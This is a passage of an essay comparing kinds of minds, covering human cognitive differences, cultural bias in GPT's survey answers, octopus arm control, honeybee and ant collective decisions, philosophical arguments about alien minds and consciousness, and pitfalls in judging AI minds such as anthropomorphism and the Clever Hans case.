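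The argument allows some exceptions. Men and women have different reproductive organs, but both sexes carry almost all the genes for both designs, and a gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch between them. A single gene can also make a useful difference, such as the ability to digest milk in adulthood. People can also differ in degree, such as in how easily they get angry. Tooby and Cosmides compare most heritable differences to 10,000 microscopic lesions, plus a few larger ones, placed at random in brains that were originally identical.

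The inability to feel pain fits this account well, because a fault in one gene disables one part of a system that other people have intact. Aphantasia looks more like a difference of degree, since people's scores range from no imagery to images like real sight. MX's substitute method used the ability to compare angles by eye, which people with imagery also have. All of these differences fit within one design, but they show that people can combine the same basic parts into different procedures, just as one person can add 36 and 59 by carrying and another by rounding.

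Tooby and Cosmides distinguish innate psychology, which they think everyone shares, from manifest psychology, which is what innate psychology produces in particular circumstances. Cultural differences can hardly count against this theory, because it could explain almost any of them as manifest psychology. The Awetý results are compatible with it, since Awetý and Portuguese speakers were about equally accurate at judging which of two groups of dots was larger. Tooby and Cosmides also cite estimates that 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within local groups, which makes deep inherited differences between peoples unlikely.

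Even if Tooby and Cosmides are right about genes, cultures could still differ a great deal in their methods of thinking. Counting, for example, is a complex procedure with parts that depend on one another, but sexual reproduction can't break it up because children learn it from other people.

### Which humans?

All this makes it unclear what people mean when they say that an AI system performs or thinks "like a human". In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) complained that AI researchers were making such claims without saying which people they had in mind. Much psychological research concerns people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, who are unusual by global standards.

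Atari and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries and territories. GPT's answers were most like those from the United States and Uruguay and least like those from places such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. Across the 49 countries with suitable data, the correlation between a country's cultural distance from the United States and its similarity to GPT was −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Similarity to GPT correlated even more strongly with national wealth, at 0.85, so the results don't show which aspect of being WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) matters most.

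"Which Humans?" also tested how GPT groups things. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", a person can pair hair with beard because both belong to one category, or hair with shampoo because people use them together. People in WEIRD societies are more likely to pair by category. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

GPT's answers were closest to those of WEIRD populations, but they did not match them in every respect. When Atari and colleagues broke the survey answers down into their main dimensions of variation, GPT differed from every human population on two of the first twenty. Newer models have long since replaced that version of GPT, so the particular rankings are out of date.

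Later research involving Atari suggests that asking questions in English was not the only cause of the problem. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* reports that the researchers surveyed 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and then questioned AI models in the local languages, including Arabic and Urdu. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. This is a somewhat different failing, because a model can misjudge what people in Pakistan value whether or not its own answers resemble theirs.

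Comparisons of ability also depend on which humans are chosen, because the same AI system could rank at a different percentile against a different sample. Google DeepMind's proposed cognitive profiles specify a comparison group with at least an upper secondary education. That requirement would probably exclude most of the Awetý participants, none of whom had formal education outside their community.

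Comparisons of mechanism have the same problem. Suppose an AI system solved mental rotation tasks accurately and took equally long at every angle. It would look alien compared with the ten people in MX's comparison group, but fairly human compared with MX. Anyone who calls a mechanism alien should therefore compare it with the whole range of methods people use, including the rare ones.

### Beyond the human range

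People can have one ability without another that usually accompanies it. MX could reason about shapes without picturing them, and the veteran knew facts about his life but could not relive the events. So lacking imagery or pain is not enough to put an AI system outside the human range. But these cases don't show that a mind could lack all these things at once, because each person lacked only one ability and could make up for it with others. MX could compare angles by eye because he still had normal vision and a lifetime's experience of solid objects.

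The differences between people therefore set only a minimum for how varied minds can be. Everyone in these studies had a human body and a brain with the same evolutionary history, and had grown up among other people. Features that all of them share might be necessary for any mind, or might just come with being human. For example, people who can't feel pain get badly hurt, which helps explain why nearly everyone can feel it. But that explanation depends on having a body that can be injured, so it gives no reason to expect pain in a mind without such a body.

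## What do octopuses, bees and ants show about other kinds of mind?

Some animals lack features that all people share. An octopus has most of its neurons outside its brain. Honeybee swarms and ant colonies make choices that no single insect makes. Yet they all solve problems familiar to people, such as finding food or choosing a home.

### One octopus or nine?

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a dog. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (Carls-Diamante, 2022) puts 45 to 50 million in the central brain, 120 to 180 million in the optic lobes, which process vision, and 350 million in the arms. Each arm therefore has about 44 million, nearly as many as the central brain. Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, optic lobes and arms, which suggests that the arms themselves process much of what they sense.

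Early experimenters cut off octopus arms and found that the suckers still gripped things for up to three hours. A severed arm pricked with a needle pulled away, much as an attached arm does. The brain seems to choose an action, such as reaching, and leave the details to the arm. Electrically stimulating the brain's highest movement centres made several arms move in the same way, and never moved one arm alone. The human brain contains maps of the body, in which each spot corresponds to a body part, but these experiments found no such map in the octopus. Carls-Diamante points out that an octopus arm has no skeleton and can bend anywhere along its length, so a map would have to track an enormous number of positions. Chemicals in the octopus's skin stop its arms from grabbing one another, so it doesn't need to know where they are to prevent this.

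The way an octopus controls its arms is less alien than it sounds. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* compares the circuits in the arms to the vertebrate spinal cord, which can produce walking movements and pull a limb away from harm with little help from the brain.

Octopuses can learn to guide a single arm by sight, though some researchers had doubted that an octopus could use its brain to guide a single arm at all. *Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm* (Gutnick, Byrne and colleagues, 2011) describes a maze in which an octopus had to send one arm to whichever of three compartments had a visual marker. The octopuses learned to do it. Because they could see the target, the experiment didn't establish whether the brain also uses what the arm feels.

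Gutnick, Zullo and colleagues (2020), in *Use of Peripheral Sensory Information for Central Nervous Control of Arm Movement*, therefore hid the arm inside an opaque, Y-shaped tube. According to *Do octopuses' arms have a mind of their own?*, published by OIST, the Okinawa institute where Gutnick had worked, both branches held food, but a net blocked it in the wrong one. Five of six octopuses learned whether to push an arm left or right. Five of another six learned to choose a branch by whether it was rough or smooth, regardless of which side it was on. The octopuses could then solve the mazes with arms they had not used in training. If each arm learned separately, a new arm would have had to start from scratch, so the learning must have taken place centrally. Gutnick describes the animal as having "one brain and eight very clever arms".

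The experiments involved few animals, and they don't show that the brain controls every bend of an arm. *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* reports that octopuses often used three to five arms at once to explore a dome and handle an object hidden inside. It suggests the arms could make the sweeping search movements with little or no central control.

These facts have also led to a dispute about consciousness. In *The octopus and the unity of consciousness* (2017), Carls-Diamante argued that if an animal's consciousness is organised like its nervous system, an octopus may not have a unified experience. In a later paper, she proposed that each arm might have a simple awareness of its own, because an arm both senses and acts, even when severed. She also draws on a theory that consciousness helps to stop parts of the body from working against each other, which could be useful in an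 arm that can move in so many ways. She compares the octopus to people whose brain hemispheres surgeons have separated, and who show signs of two minds mostly in special experiments. An arm's separate awareness might likewise show only when the arm is detached.

Carls-Diamante calls her proposal speculative and accepts that evidence is accumulating for a single field of experience in the intact animal. Mather (2021), in *The Case for Octopus Consciousness*, notes that most animals whose nervous systems have left and right halves divide some functions between them, so some division is normal. A severed arm that pulls away from a needle can control itself, but that doesn't establish that it has experiences. A spinal cord can produce a similar reflex, and few people think a spinal cord has experiences of its own.

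Whether an octopus has one mind or several is clearer for cognition, though the answer depends on the ability. An octopus learns a maze as one animal, but its arms separately work out many details of movement.

### How a swarm chooses a home

In spring, several thousand honeybees leave their hive with the queen and gather in a cluster nearby. Several hundred of the oldest bees scout for a new home, usually a hollow tree. A scout that finds one judges its volume, entrance and height above the ground. She then returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance that signals where the site is and how good she thinks it is. Other scouts visit the site and may dance for it too. Scouts stop dancing after a while and soon stop visiting the site, so support for it decays.

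If two sites are equally good, the swarm could get stuck or try to fly in two directions at once. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, found that scouts can prevent this with a stop signal, in which a scout butts a dancer with her head while giving a short buzz. One signal rarely has an immediate effect, but several make the dancer more likely to stop dancing.

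To find out which bees were sending stop signals to which, Seeley and colleagues took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nest holes. They offered each swarm two identical nest boxes and marked the scouts at one box with pink paint and those at the other with yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts for the other box and 24 from scouts for their own. At this stage, 66 per cent of dancers in these swarms received stop signals, compared with 26 per cent in two other swarms that were offered only one box.

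The swarm chooses a site once the number of scouts for it reaches a threshold, called a quorum. Scouts then make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up for flight. Seeley and colleagues found that from then on, scouts silenced dancers for both boxes at similar rates, which helps gather all the scouts before the swarm leaves.

Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, model the choice using four processes: discovery, abandonment, recruitment and stop signals. A small example with invented numbers shows how these can break a tie. Suppose there are 100 scouts and two equally good sites, A and B. In each round:

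- 10 per cent of the uncommitted scouts discover A by themselves, and another 10 per cent discover B;
- 15 per cent of the scouts committed to each site give up;
- each committed scout recruits 0.5 per cent of the uncommitted scouts;
- if there are stop signals, each committed scout also silences 1.2 per cent of the rival scouts, who become uncommitted.

Without stop signals, the swarm settles at 40 scouts for each site and 20 uncommitted. Suppose A gets ahead by chance, with 42 scouts to B's 38. In the next round A recruits 4.2 scouts and B recruits 3.8, which adds 0.4 to A's lead. But 6.3 of A's scouts give up, compared with 5.7 of B's, which cuts the lead by 0.6. So the lead shrinks from 4 to 3.8, and it keeps shrinking in later rounds.

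With stop signals, a tied swarm has 25 scouts for each site and 50 uncommitted. Suppose A again gets ahead by 4, with 27 scouts to B's 23. As before, scouts giving up reduces the lead by 0.6. The stop signals remove about 7.5 scouts from each side, so they don't change the lead directly. But there are now 50 uncommitted scouts to recruit, so A gains 6.75 and B gains 5.75, which adds 1.0 to the lead. The lead grows from 4 to 4.4 and continues to grow.

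| Round | A, no stop signals | B, no stop signals | A, with stop signals | B, with stop signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 38 | 27 | 23 |
| 10 | 41 | 39 | 30 | 20 |
| 20 | 41 | 39 | 39 | 14 |
| 30 | 40 | 40 | 55 | 7 |
| Final state | 40 | 40 | 66 | 4 |

If the quorum is 60, the swarm with stop signals chooses A after about 35 rounds, while the swarm without them never chooses. The stop signals break the tie by keeping enough scouts uncommitted for the larger group to recruit. In this example, the tie would persist if the signals were too infrequent, with each scout silencing less than about 0.25% of her rivals per round.

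Gray, Franci and colleagues (2017) explain in *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* that a swarm needs less stop signalling to break a tie between good nest sites than between poor ones. A swarm can therefore choose quickly between two good sites but wait for a better one when both are poor. *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* (2016) notes that real swarms can pick one superior site over four inferior ones. Pais and colleagues think this requires the swarm to stay undecided between the mediocre sites until scouts find the good one.

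A bee swarm can choose between two sites without any bee comparing them. Seeley and colleagues point out that the process closely resembles a model of decision-making in primate brains. In that model, groups of neurons build up noisy evidence for different options and inhibit one another until one group reaches a threshold. The comparison is between two simplified models, so it may miss differences between real swarms and real brains. It still suggests that a swarm can make decisions in a fairly familiar way even though its parts are alien.

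### Ant colonies and liquid brains

Ant colonies can store information outside the ants. In many species, an ant that finds food leaves a trail of scented chemicals on her way home, and other ants tend to follow the strongest scent. The trail acts as a memory of where the food is, even if no ant remembers the whole route. If two paths lead to the same food, ants on the shorter one get back sooner, so scent builds up faster there and attracts more ants. When the food runs out, ants stop renewing the trail and the scent evaporates.

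Colonies also adjust their foraging according to how often ants meet. The biologist Deborah Gordon found that desert harvester ants in the American Southwest are more likely to leave the nest to forage when they often meet ants returning with seeds. Foragers return more quickly when food is plentiful, so the colony sends out more of them at those times without any ant surveying the food supply. Gordon also found that older colonies responded to disturbances more consistently than younger ones, although their workers were no older. This difference may come from size rather than experience, because older colonies are larger and that could change how often ants meet.

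Ricard Solé, a complex systems researcher, and his colleagues distinguish "liquid" brains from "solid" ones. In a solid brain, such as a person's, neurons stay in place and keep their connections, so the brain can learn by strengthening or weakening them. In a liquid brain, such as an ant colony, the units move around and keep meeting different partners. The colony can't store a memory in the connection between two particular ants, because they may never meet again. It has to store memories elsewhere, such as in trails, the number of ants doing each job, or changes within individual ants. By this standard an octopus has a solid brain, although its connections extend throughout its body.

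### When different brains find the same answer

Animals with very different brains can also arrive at similar solutions, which biologists call convergence. Crows and apes are a well-known example. Their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago, and a crow's forebrain lacks the six-layered cortex that apes have. In 2007, Natacha Mendes and colleagues showed five orangutans a peanut floating out of reach in a tube. All five spat water into the tube until they could reach the peanut. Two years later, Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery gave rooks, which belong to the crow family, a similar problem with a floating worm. The rooks raised the water level by dropping in stones.

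The two kinds of brain may still solve the problem in different ways. A rook might understand that stones raise water, or it might just repeat whatever brings the worm closer.

Octopuses independently evolved some traits that resemble those of vertebrates and others that differ from them. Carls-Diamante describes their eyes as comparable to those of vertebrates. The vertical lobe of their brain plays a role in memory like that of the vertebrate hippocampus, and removing it impairs long-term memory for new tasks. In one experiment, identically dressed people visited octopuses for several days, some bringing food and others poking them with a brush. The octopuses learned to approach the feeders and to avoid or attack the others. But octopuses control their arms, which have no fixed joints, in a way that would make little sense for an animal with elbows.

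This suggests that convergence is more likely when a problem has few good solutions and the animals face similar constraints. Controlling an octopus's arms is a problem that people don't have, and the octopus solves it in a correspondingly strange way. But there are only a few cases, and they aren't fully independent. Crows and apes inherited the same basic plan of the vertebrate brain, and even octopuses have neurons, as we do.

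### How far the comparison with AI goes

Animals show that intelligent behaviour doesn't require a human brain, but they are imperfect models of AI. A language model is closer to a solid brain than a liquid one because its connections stay in place. Several AI agents that leave notes for one another in shared files are more like an ant colony, with the notes serving as trails. But each ant has only a small part of the colony's information, while each copy of a language model has everything stored in the shared weights. A bee swarm can also benefit from many separate judgements of a site because the errors may partly cancel out. Copies of one model are likely to make the same errors, so having them vote may help much less.

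Every animal has a metabolism, a body it must keep alive and ancestors in common with us. An octopus sleeps, gets hungry and pulls away from injury. Features that all animals share may therefore be essential to living things but not to minds in general.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks this shared biology matters a lot. He has called the octopus the nearest thing to an alien mind we are likely to meet on Earth. But in an interview with Shai Tubali for Big Think, he also treated it as related to us in a way that AI may never be. Seth argues that brains can't be separated from the living material they are made of. Real neurons fire partly for metabolic and chemical reasons, and animals act under time pressure. An algorithm could loop forever, whereas a person would eventually get thirsty and do something else.

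Seth develops this position in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. IAI's *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation* describes biological naturalism as the view that the biological details of a nervous system might affect whether something has a mind. Seth's version is about consciousness, and *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* notes that he leaves open the possibility of conscious AI that is "in some relevant sense alive".

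Functionalists reply that mental states depend on what a system does and how it is organised, not on what it is made of. On this view, shared ancestry is only indirect evidence, so Seth needs to show which biological features matter and why nothing else could do their job. *Diverse Intelligence*, a commentary on his article, expresses doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could support consciousness, because very simple systems have unexpected abilities and hybrids of evolved and engineered materials exist.

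Honeybee swarms provide only limited support for functionalism. A swarm may decide much as a brain does, but it consists of living animals, each with its own brain. Gray and colleagues provide a better example with their equations for engineered networks, such as groups of mobile sensors. The equations reproduce how a swarm chooses, including how it chooses quickly between equally good options, so at least this way of making decisions doesn't require life.

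That result doesn't show whether feeling requires life. Seth suspects that every conscious experience rests on a basic feeling of being alive, though he told Tubali he had no idea whether this was right. He also thinks a system could understand something without being conscious. His kinship argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that an AI feels hunger or pain than to doubt that it can reason.

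## What can reasoning about extraterrestrials teach?

Every animal on Earth is related to us, so even studying an octopus can't show which features of a mind depend on that shared history. Intelligent beings from another planet would share neither ancestors nor culture with us. Nobody has found any, so scientists and philosophers have to reason from general principles about what such minds might be like. Some expect them to be partly familiar, and others think we might never understand them.

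### Ideas that any mind would find

Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, predicted in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that people and intelligent aliens would be able to converse if the aliens were willing. He gave two reasons.

Minsky expected aliens to think in terms of objects, causes and goals, because every creature has limited time, space and materials. A scene with 50 features contains about a quadrillion possible combinations. An animal that treated each combination as a separate case would never see the same thing twice, so it could never learn from experience. Dividing the scene into objects solves this problem, because what the animal learns about a predator in one place still applies in another.

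His other reason is that some ideas are much simpler than anything else that does the same job, so almost any search will find them first. He and his student Daniel Bobrow explored this by going through the simplest possible Turing machines one by one. These are imaginary computers that follow a list of rules for reading and writing symbols. Of the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols one symbol longer, again and again, which is a simple form of counting.

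Small changes to arithmetic also have large consequences. Suppose 139 and 145 were the same number. Subtracting 139 from each gives 0 = 6, so adding or removing 6 makes no difference, and 4 + 5 equals 3 as well as 9. A farmer with 9 sheep could then correctly record 3. Minsky concluded that anything resembling arithmetic is either exactly arithmetic or unthinkably complicated, so aliens who count things should have the same arithmetic as we do.

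The sheep example is more convincing than the search, because making a string longer is much simpler than multiplying, and which programs are simplest depends partly on the kind of computer that runs them. Minsky called his arguments "very weak". He expected them to fail for complicated ideas, which can have many variations, and perhaps for aliens so advanced that they no longer care about survival or control of the physical world.

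### What evolution might repeat

The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum uses evolution to work out what alien minds might share with those of animals on Earth. In an excerpt from *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2021) on Literary Hub, he points out that animals as different as dogs, fish and bees can learn that an action brings a reward. Researchers have trained bees to push a small ball into a goal for sugar. Kershenbaum thinks that any alien animals that evolved intelligence to solve problems must be able to learn this way too. He assumes that natural selection favours useful abilities on other planets as it does here.

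Learning also has disadvantages, which Dornhaus illustrates with two kinds of bee in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*. Some cactus bees feed from a single species of cactus and recognise its flowers by instinct. Bumblebees can learn to use almost any flower, but a young one may take quite a while to learn what a flower is. Instinct works better if the environment stays the same for many generations. Learning also doesn't help if the environment changes too fast or gives unreliable clues. This doesn't contradict Kershenbaum's claim, which is only about aliens that are already intelligent. But if flexible learning is part of what "intelligent" means, his claim is nearly true by definition.

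In *Contingency and convergence* (2020), the philosopher Rachell Powell investigates whether repeated evolution on Earth can reveal laws that hold for life elsewhere. She told the physicist Sean Carroll in an interview that natural selection alone predicts very little. It ensures that better-adapted variants tend to spread, but which variants are better adapted depends on local conditions. Intelligence is an advantage in some conditions, while in others an unintelligent grazer does better. Powell also warned against what she calls the bundling fallacy, the assumption that traits found together on Earth would occur together elsewhere. The film *Arrival*, for example, gives its intelligent aliens bodies like those of octopuses and cuttlefish, though intelligence doesn't require such a body.

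Powell nevertheless thinks that some features of minds are likely to recur. Brains evolved separately in arthropods, vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses. Powell also sees strong evidence that bees, like people, perceive a unified world of objects arranged in space. Our existence can't show that such minds are common, because we had to come from a planet where at least one evolved. Several separate origins are better evidence, since we could have existed without the others. But those animals share some inherited mechanisms, and Powell cautions that repetitions with different causes aren't all equally strong evidence against chance.

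She is much more doubtful about cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what the last one invented. By her account, people had language, cooperation and other relevant abilities for perhaps hundreds of thousands of years before their technology began to advance quickly. After a huge volcanic eruption more than 70,000 years ago, the human population may have stayed near 20,000 for tens of thousands of years, and we could easily have died out. In a project summary for the Templeton Foundation, she concludes that minds with complex cognition are probably common if complex multicellular life is, but that technological species are probably rare. Dornhaus also expects humanlike intelligence to be rare, but for a different reason. She suspects that the human brain grew partly because intelligence impressed potential mates, which would make its size an evolutionary accident like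 the peacock's tail.

### Living oceans and alien physics

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined aliens that people never come to understand. In his novel *Solaris* (1961), a single living ocean covers most of a planet. Scientists spend generations cataloguing the enormous shapes it makes, but they can't communicate with it. When the ocean produces copies of people from the researchers' memories, the researchers can't tell whether it is experimenting on them, offering gifts or doing something with no purpose they would recognise. In *His Master's Voice* (1968), scientists use part of a signal from space to make a strange substance, but they never discover what the signal means. In his essays in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), Lem also questions the habit of imagining advanced civilisations as larger versions of our own.

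Lem's novels show that such a mind is conceivable, though not that one is likely. The ocean in *Solaris* has no rivals or companions, so it doesn't face the pressures that make animals on Earth compete and communicate. Minsky's and Kershenbaum's arguments would apply much better to a planet with many creatures.

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about science. Carl Sagan and others argued that aliens live in the same universe as we do, so they would discover the same laws, which would give us something to talk about. In *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science*, Rescher (1987) calls this the "one-world one-science" argument and rejects it. He thinks science depends on the investigators as well as on nature, so alien science could differ in its formulation, topics and concepts. In *Do aliens do physics?*, Whiteson (2026) adds that aliens might understand time and causality differently,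 or develop technology without any theory behind it.

Human physics offers some support for Rescher. Physicists can predict a ball's path from the forces on it at each moment, or by comparing whole possible paths and selecting the one that satisfies a mathematical condition. The two methods give the same path but describe the world quite differently, and an alien species might know only one of them. But physicists have learned to translate between the two. Rescher's stronger claim in *Extraterrestrial Science*, that we must presume we could not get intellectual access to the science of remote aliens, seems too strong. People can't sense radio waves, yet they have built instruments to detect them and theories to explain them. Having different bodies from the aliens would make their science harder for us to understand, but not necessarily impossible.

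### Could a mind be wholly untranslatable?

In his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson questioned whether it makes sense to speak of a conceptual scheme, or basic way of dividing up the world, that is totally different from ours. He took two groups to share a scheme if each could translate the other's language. Beings with a wholly different scheme would therefore have a language that we could never translate. But if we couldn't interpret any of an alien's sounds, it is hard to see what evidence could show that the sounds were a language.

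Davidson thought this was too quick, since it nearly makes being translatable part of the definition of a language. His longer argument is that interpreting anyone at all requires finding a great deal of agreement with them. Suppose an alien makes a certain sound whenever it rains. You can translate the sound as "it's raining" only if you assume that the alien is usually right about whether it's raining. If your translations made most of its beliefs about its surroundings false, you would have more reason to doubt the translations than to conclude that the alien had a different conceptual scheme.

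Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that reality may include things we could never conceive of. He imagined a population whose members never develop beyond the mental age of nine and so couldn't understand general relativity. If one of them speculated that some truths were beyond the whole group's grasp, they would be right, even though nobody in the group could give an example. Beings more advanced than we are might likewise understand things that we can't.

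In *Nagel on Conceivability*, Edward (2009) argues that Nagel made no convincing case against the view that everything real must be conceivable by us. Edward offers a different argument against the view, which he also takes as a reason to deny that Davidson held it. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) criticises Davidson directly, using Davidson's own work to construct counterexamples.

Much of Nagel's point is compatible with Davidson's argument about interpretation. The nine-year-olds and a physicist could agree about rain, food and the number of chairs in a room, which would give them plenty of shared language to start from, but the physicist would still have concepts the children could never acquire. Davidson also resisted the idea that conceptual schemes can differ in part, because an interpreter can often treat an apparent difference in concepts as a difference in beliefs. But this hardly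 works for general relativity, since the children have no beliefs about curved spacetime for the physicist to disagree with. An alien mind could therefore be familiar enough to talk to and still have some thoughts we could never share.

Many of the aliens in philosophy are quite familiar. David Lewis imagined Martians that had hydraulics instead of a human nervous system but felt pain just as we do. Theories of meaning also tend to take people as their model. Cappelen and Dever argue that theories that explain meaning by a speaker's history and surroundings are anthropocentric. They propose making these theories more abstract so that they can apply to AI systems.

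### Consciousness without Earth's chemistry

Pober and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, argue that conscious beings could be made of materials quite different from those found in Earth's animals. Their argument has three premises:

1. The universe contains, over its whole history, at least a thousand species capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation.
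2. These species are made of substantially different materials.
3. Some species made of substantially different materials are conscious.

The first premise requires only one such species for every billion galaxies. In a survey that Pober and Schwitzgebel cite, the median scientific estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy. To support the second premise, they point out that life on Earth builds its proteins from one standard set of 20 amino acids, out of about 10<sup>54</sup> possible sets. Life in sulphuric acid might also use silicon in ways that life on Earth does not, though it would probably still need carbon for the backbone of its molecules.

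The third premise relies on a principle named after Copernicus, who argued that the Earth isn't at the centre of the universe. Pober and Schwitzgebel think that, without evidence to the contrary, we should assume that we aren't special among sophisticated species in being conscious. If only 2 per cent of those species were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to be among them.

The objection Powell raises about intelligence also applies to this appeal to luck. Only conscious beings can wonder whether they were lucky to be conscious, so they would all be in the 2 per cent, however small that group was. Powell also told Carroll that this kind of reasoning works better in physics than in biology, where much depends on unusual histories. Pober and Schwitzgebel also have an argument that doesn't depend on luck: if two species are equally good at planning, talking and cooperating, it would be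 odd for only one to be conscious unless an important functional difference explained it. They see no reason to expect every species with a different chemistry to have such a deficit.

Their conclusion is also modest. A creature built from different amino acids would count as substantially different, although it would still be alive and might resemble us much more than a computer does. Seth suspects that consciousness depends on life, so he could accept that such aliens are conscious while still doubting that a computer could be.

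Pober and Schwitzgebel also reject a well-known argument for conscious computers, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. Real neurons respond to blood flow, diffusing chemicals and tiny differences in timing, so probably only another neuron could do everything a neuron does. Humanlike consciousness might therefore need something very similar to a human brain, though other kinds of consciousness might not.

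The two philosophers disagree about what follows for computer chips. Until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, Pober assumes that current chips can't support consciousness. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept consciousness in other materials, ruling out silicon would require a specific argument. But he treats a chatbot's fluent conversation differently from an alien's. A language model learned to talk by imitating us, whereas an alien's complex communication would have developed without any human example to copy. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, he and Pober hold that the Copernican assumption no longer applies when designers build a system to mimic the outward signs of consciousness. Schwitzgebel's *New in Draft* includes ChatGPT and Claude among such systems.

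### Machines that share our culture but not our evolution

Aliens that evolved would share natural selection and scarcity with us, but none of our culture. Language models didn't evolve, and they have learned from an enormous amount of our culture. An argument about aliens therefore applies to AI only if it doesn't depend on the aliens having evolved or lacking our culture.

Minsky's argument from scarcity partly applies to language models. A model has to handle every subject with a limited number of weights, so it benefits from reusable parts. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same internal patterns for smallness in English, French and Chinese, which fits this argument well. But a language model doesn't have to find food or escape predators, so it lacks some of the pressures that Minsky expected to shape an alien's thinking.

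Minsky's argument about simple ideas gives a reason to expect other minds to get sums right, but not to expect them to use a particular method. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, can add correctly without carrying digits. Its correct answers also aren't independent evidence for Minsky's argument, because its training data was full of human arithmetic. An alien species that had independently developed the same arithmetic would be much better evidence.

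Kershenbaum's argument is much weaker for language models, because they have no ancestors that had to survive and reproduce. Developers keep some models and abandon others, but mainly based on how useful they are to people. Powell's evidence from repeated evolution doesn't apply to them either, because a model that learned from human writing didn't develop its humanlike abilities independently. Her warning about bundled traits does apply, since fluent conversation in people comes with a body, a childhood and a need for food, but a language model can converse without any of them.

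Rescher's doubts don't fit language models very well, because these models learned human science from human texts. The doubts fit AlphaFold better, since it learned to predict protein shapes mainly from biological data and may use features too complex for people to understand. We can learn little from Davidson's argument about what happens inside either system. A language model produces text in human languages, but its internal patterns aren't remarks addressed to anyone, so understanding the text doesn't show us whether those patterns match our concepts.

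Researchers can at least study those patterns directly. The scientists in *His Master's Voice* have only a signal and cannot examine whoever sent it. Researchers with access to a model's weights can run the model on the same input as often as they like, change one part of the computation and see how the answer changes.

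## How can an unfamiliar mind be tested fairly?

Even with full access to a model, researchers can misjudge it in two opposite ways. They can credit it with human traits without enough evidence, which is called anthropomorphism, or deny that it has an ability because it doesn't show it the way humans do, which is called anthropocentric bias. Researchers who study animals and babies have long struggled with both mistakes, and many of their methods also suit AI systems.

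### Seeing too much or too little

The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had a fox terrier, Tony, who could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn and knew that he first lifted the latch by accident, while looking out through the railings. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches. In 1894 Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough.

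The canon guards against anthropomorphism, but people who apply it too eagerly can make the opposite mistake. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for refusing to see humanlike traits that animals have. He argued that if two closely related species behave alike, the mental causes are probably alike too. This argument doesn't help much with language models, which share no ancestors with us.

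The philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against comparing animals with an idealised human, a mistake he calls "anthropofabulation". Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe it as defining an ability in a human-centred way while also exaggerating how good people are at it. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) gives an idea of how large the exaggeration can be, since people averaged only 28.3 per cent on a set of deliberately difficult English sentences. A model that scored 50 per cent would do poorly compared with an ideal reader but much better than the average person.

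Anthropomorphism is hard to avoid with chatbots. In the 1960s, users of Joseph Weizenbaum's simple chatbot ELIZA credited it with understanding and empathy. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call this kind of reaction "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. People readily take fluent language as a sign of a mind because, until recently, nearly everything that could hold a varied conversation was a person.

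People's judgments of a chatbot's mind also depend on how it is presented to them. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 American adults without expertise in AI to watch one of three short videos or none. One explained how language models generate text, another described their uses, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Those who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for thinking and emotion, but not for bodily capacities. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, and appeared again nine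 months later in an experiment with 604 people.

The difference is small, and the researchers measured it right after a single video. It doesn't show whose ratings were closer to the truth. But everyone was rating the same technology, so their impressions of its mind depended partly on what someone had just told them. A good test should give the same result whatever impression the tester has of the system.

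### A horse that could read faces

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, read clocks and identify composers, answering questions by tapping a hoof. Sceptics suspected his trainer was secretly giving him the answers. But Hans could answer even when the trainer was away, and an official study concluded in 1904 that his abilities were genuine.

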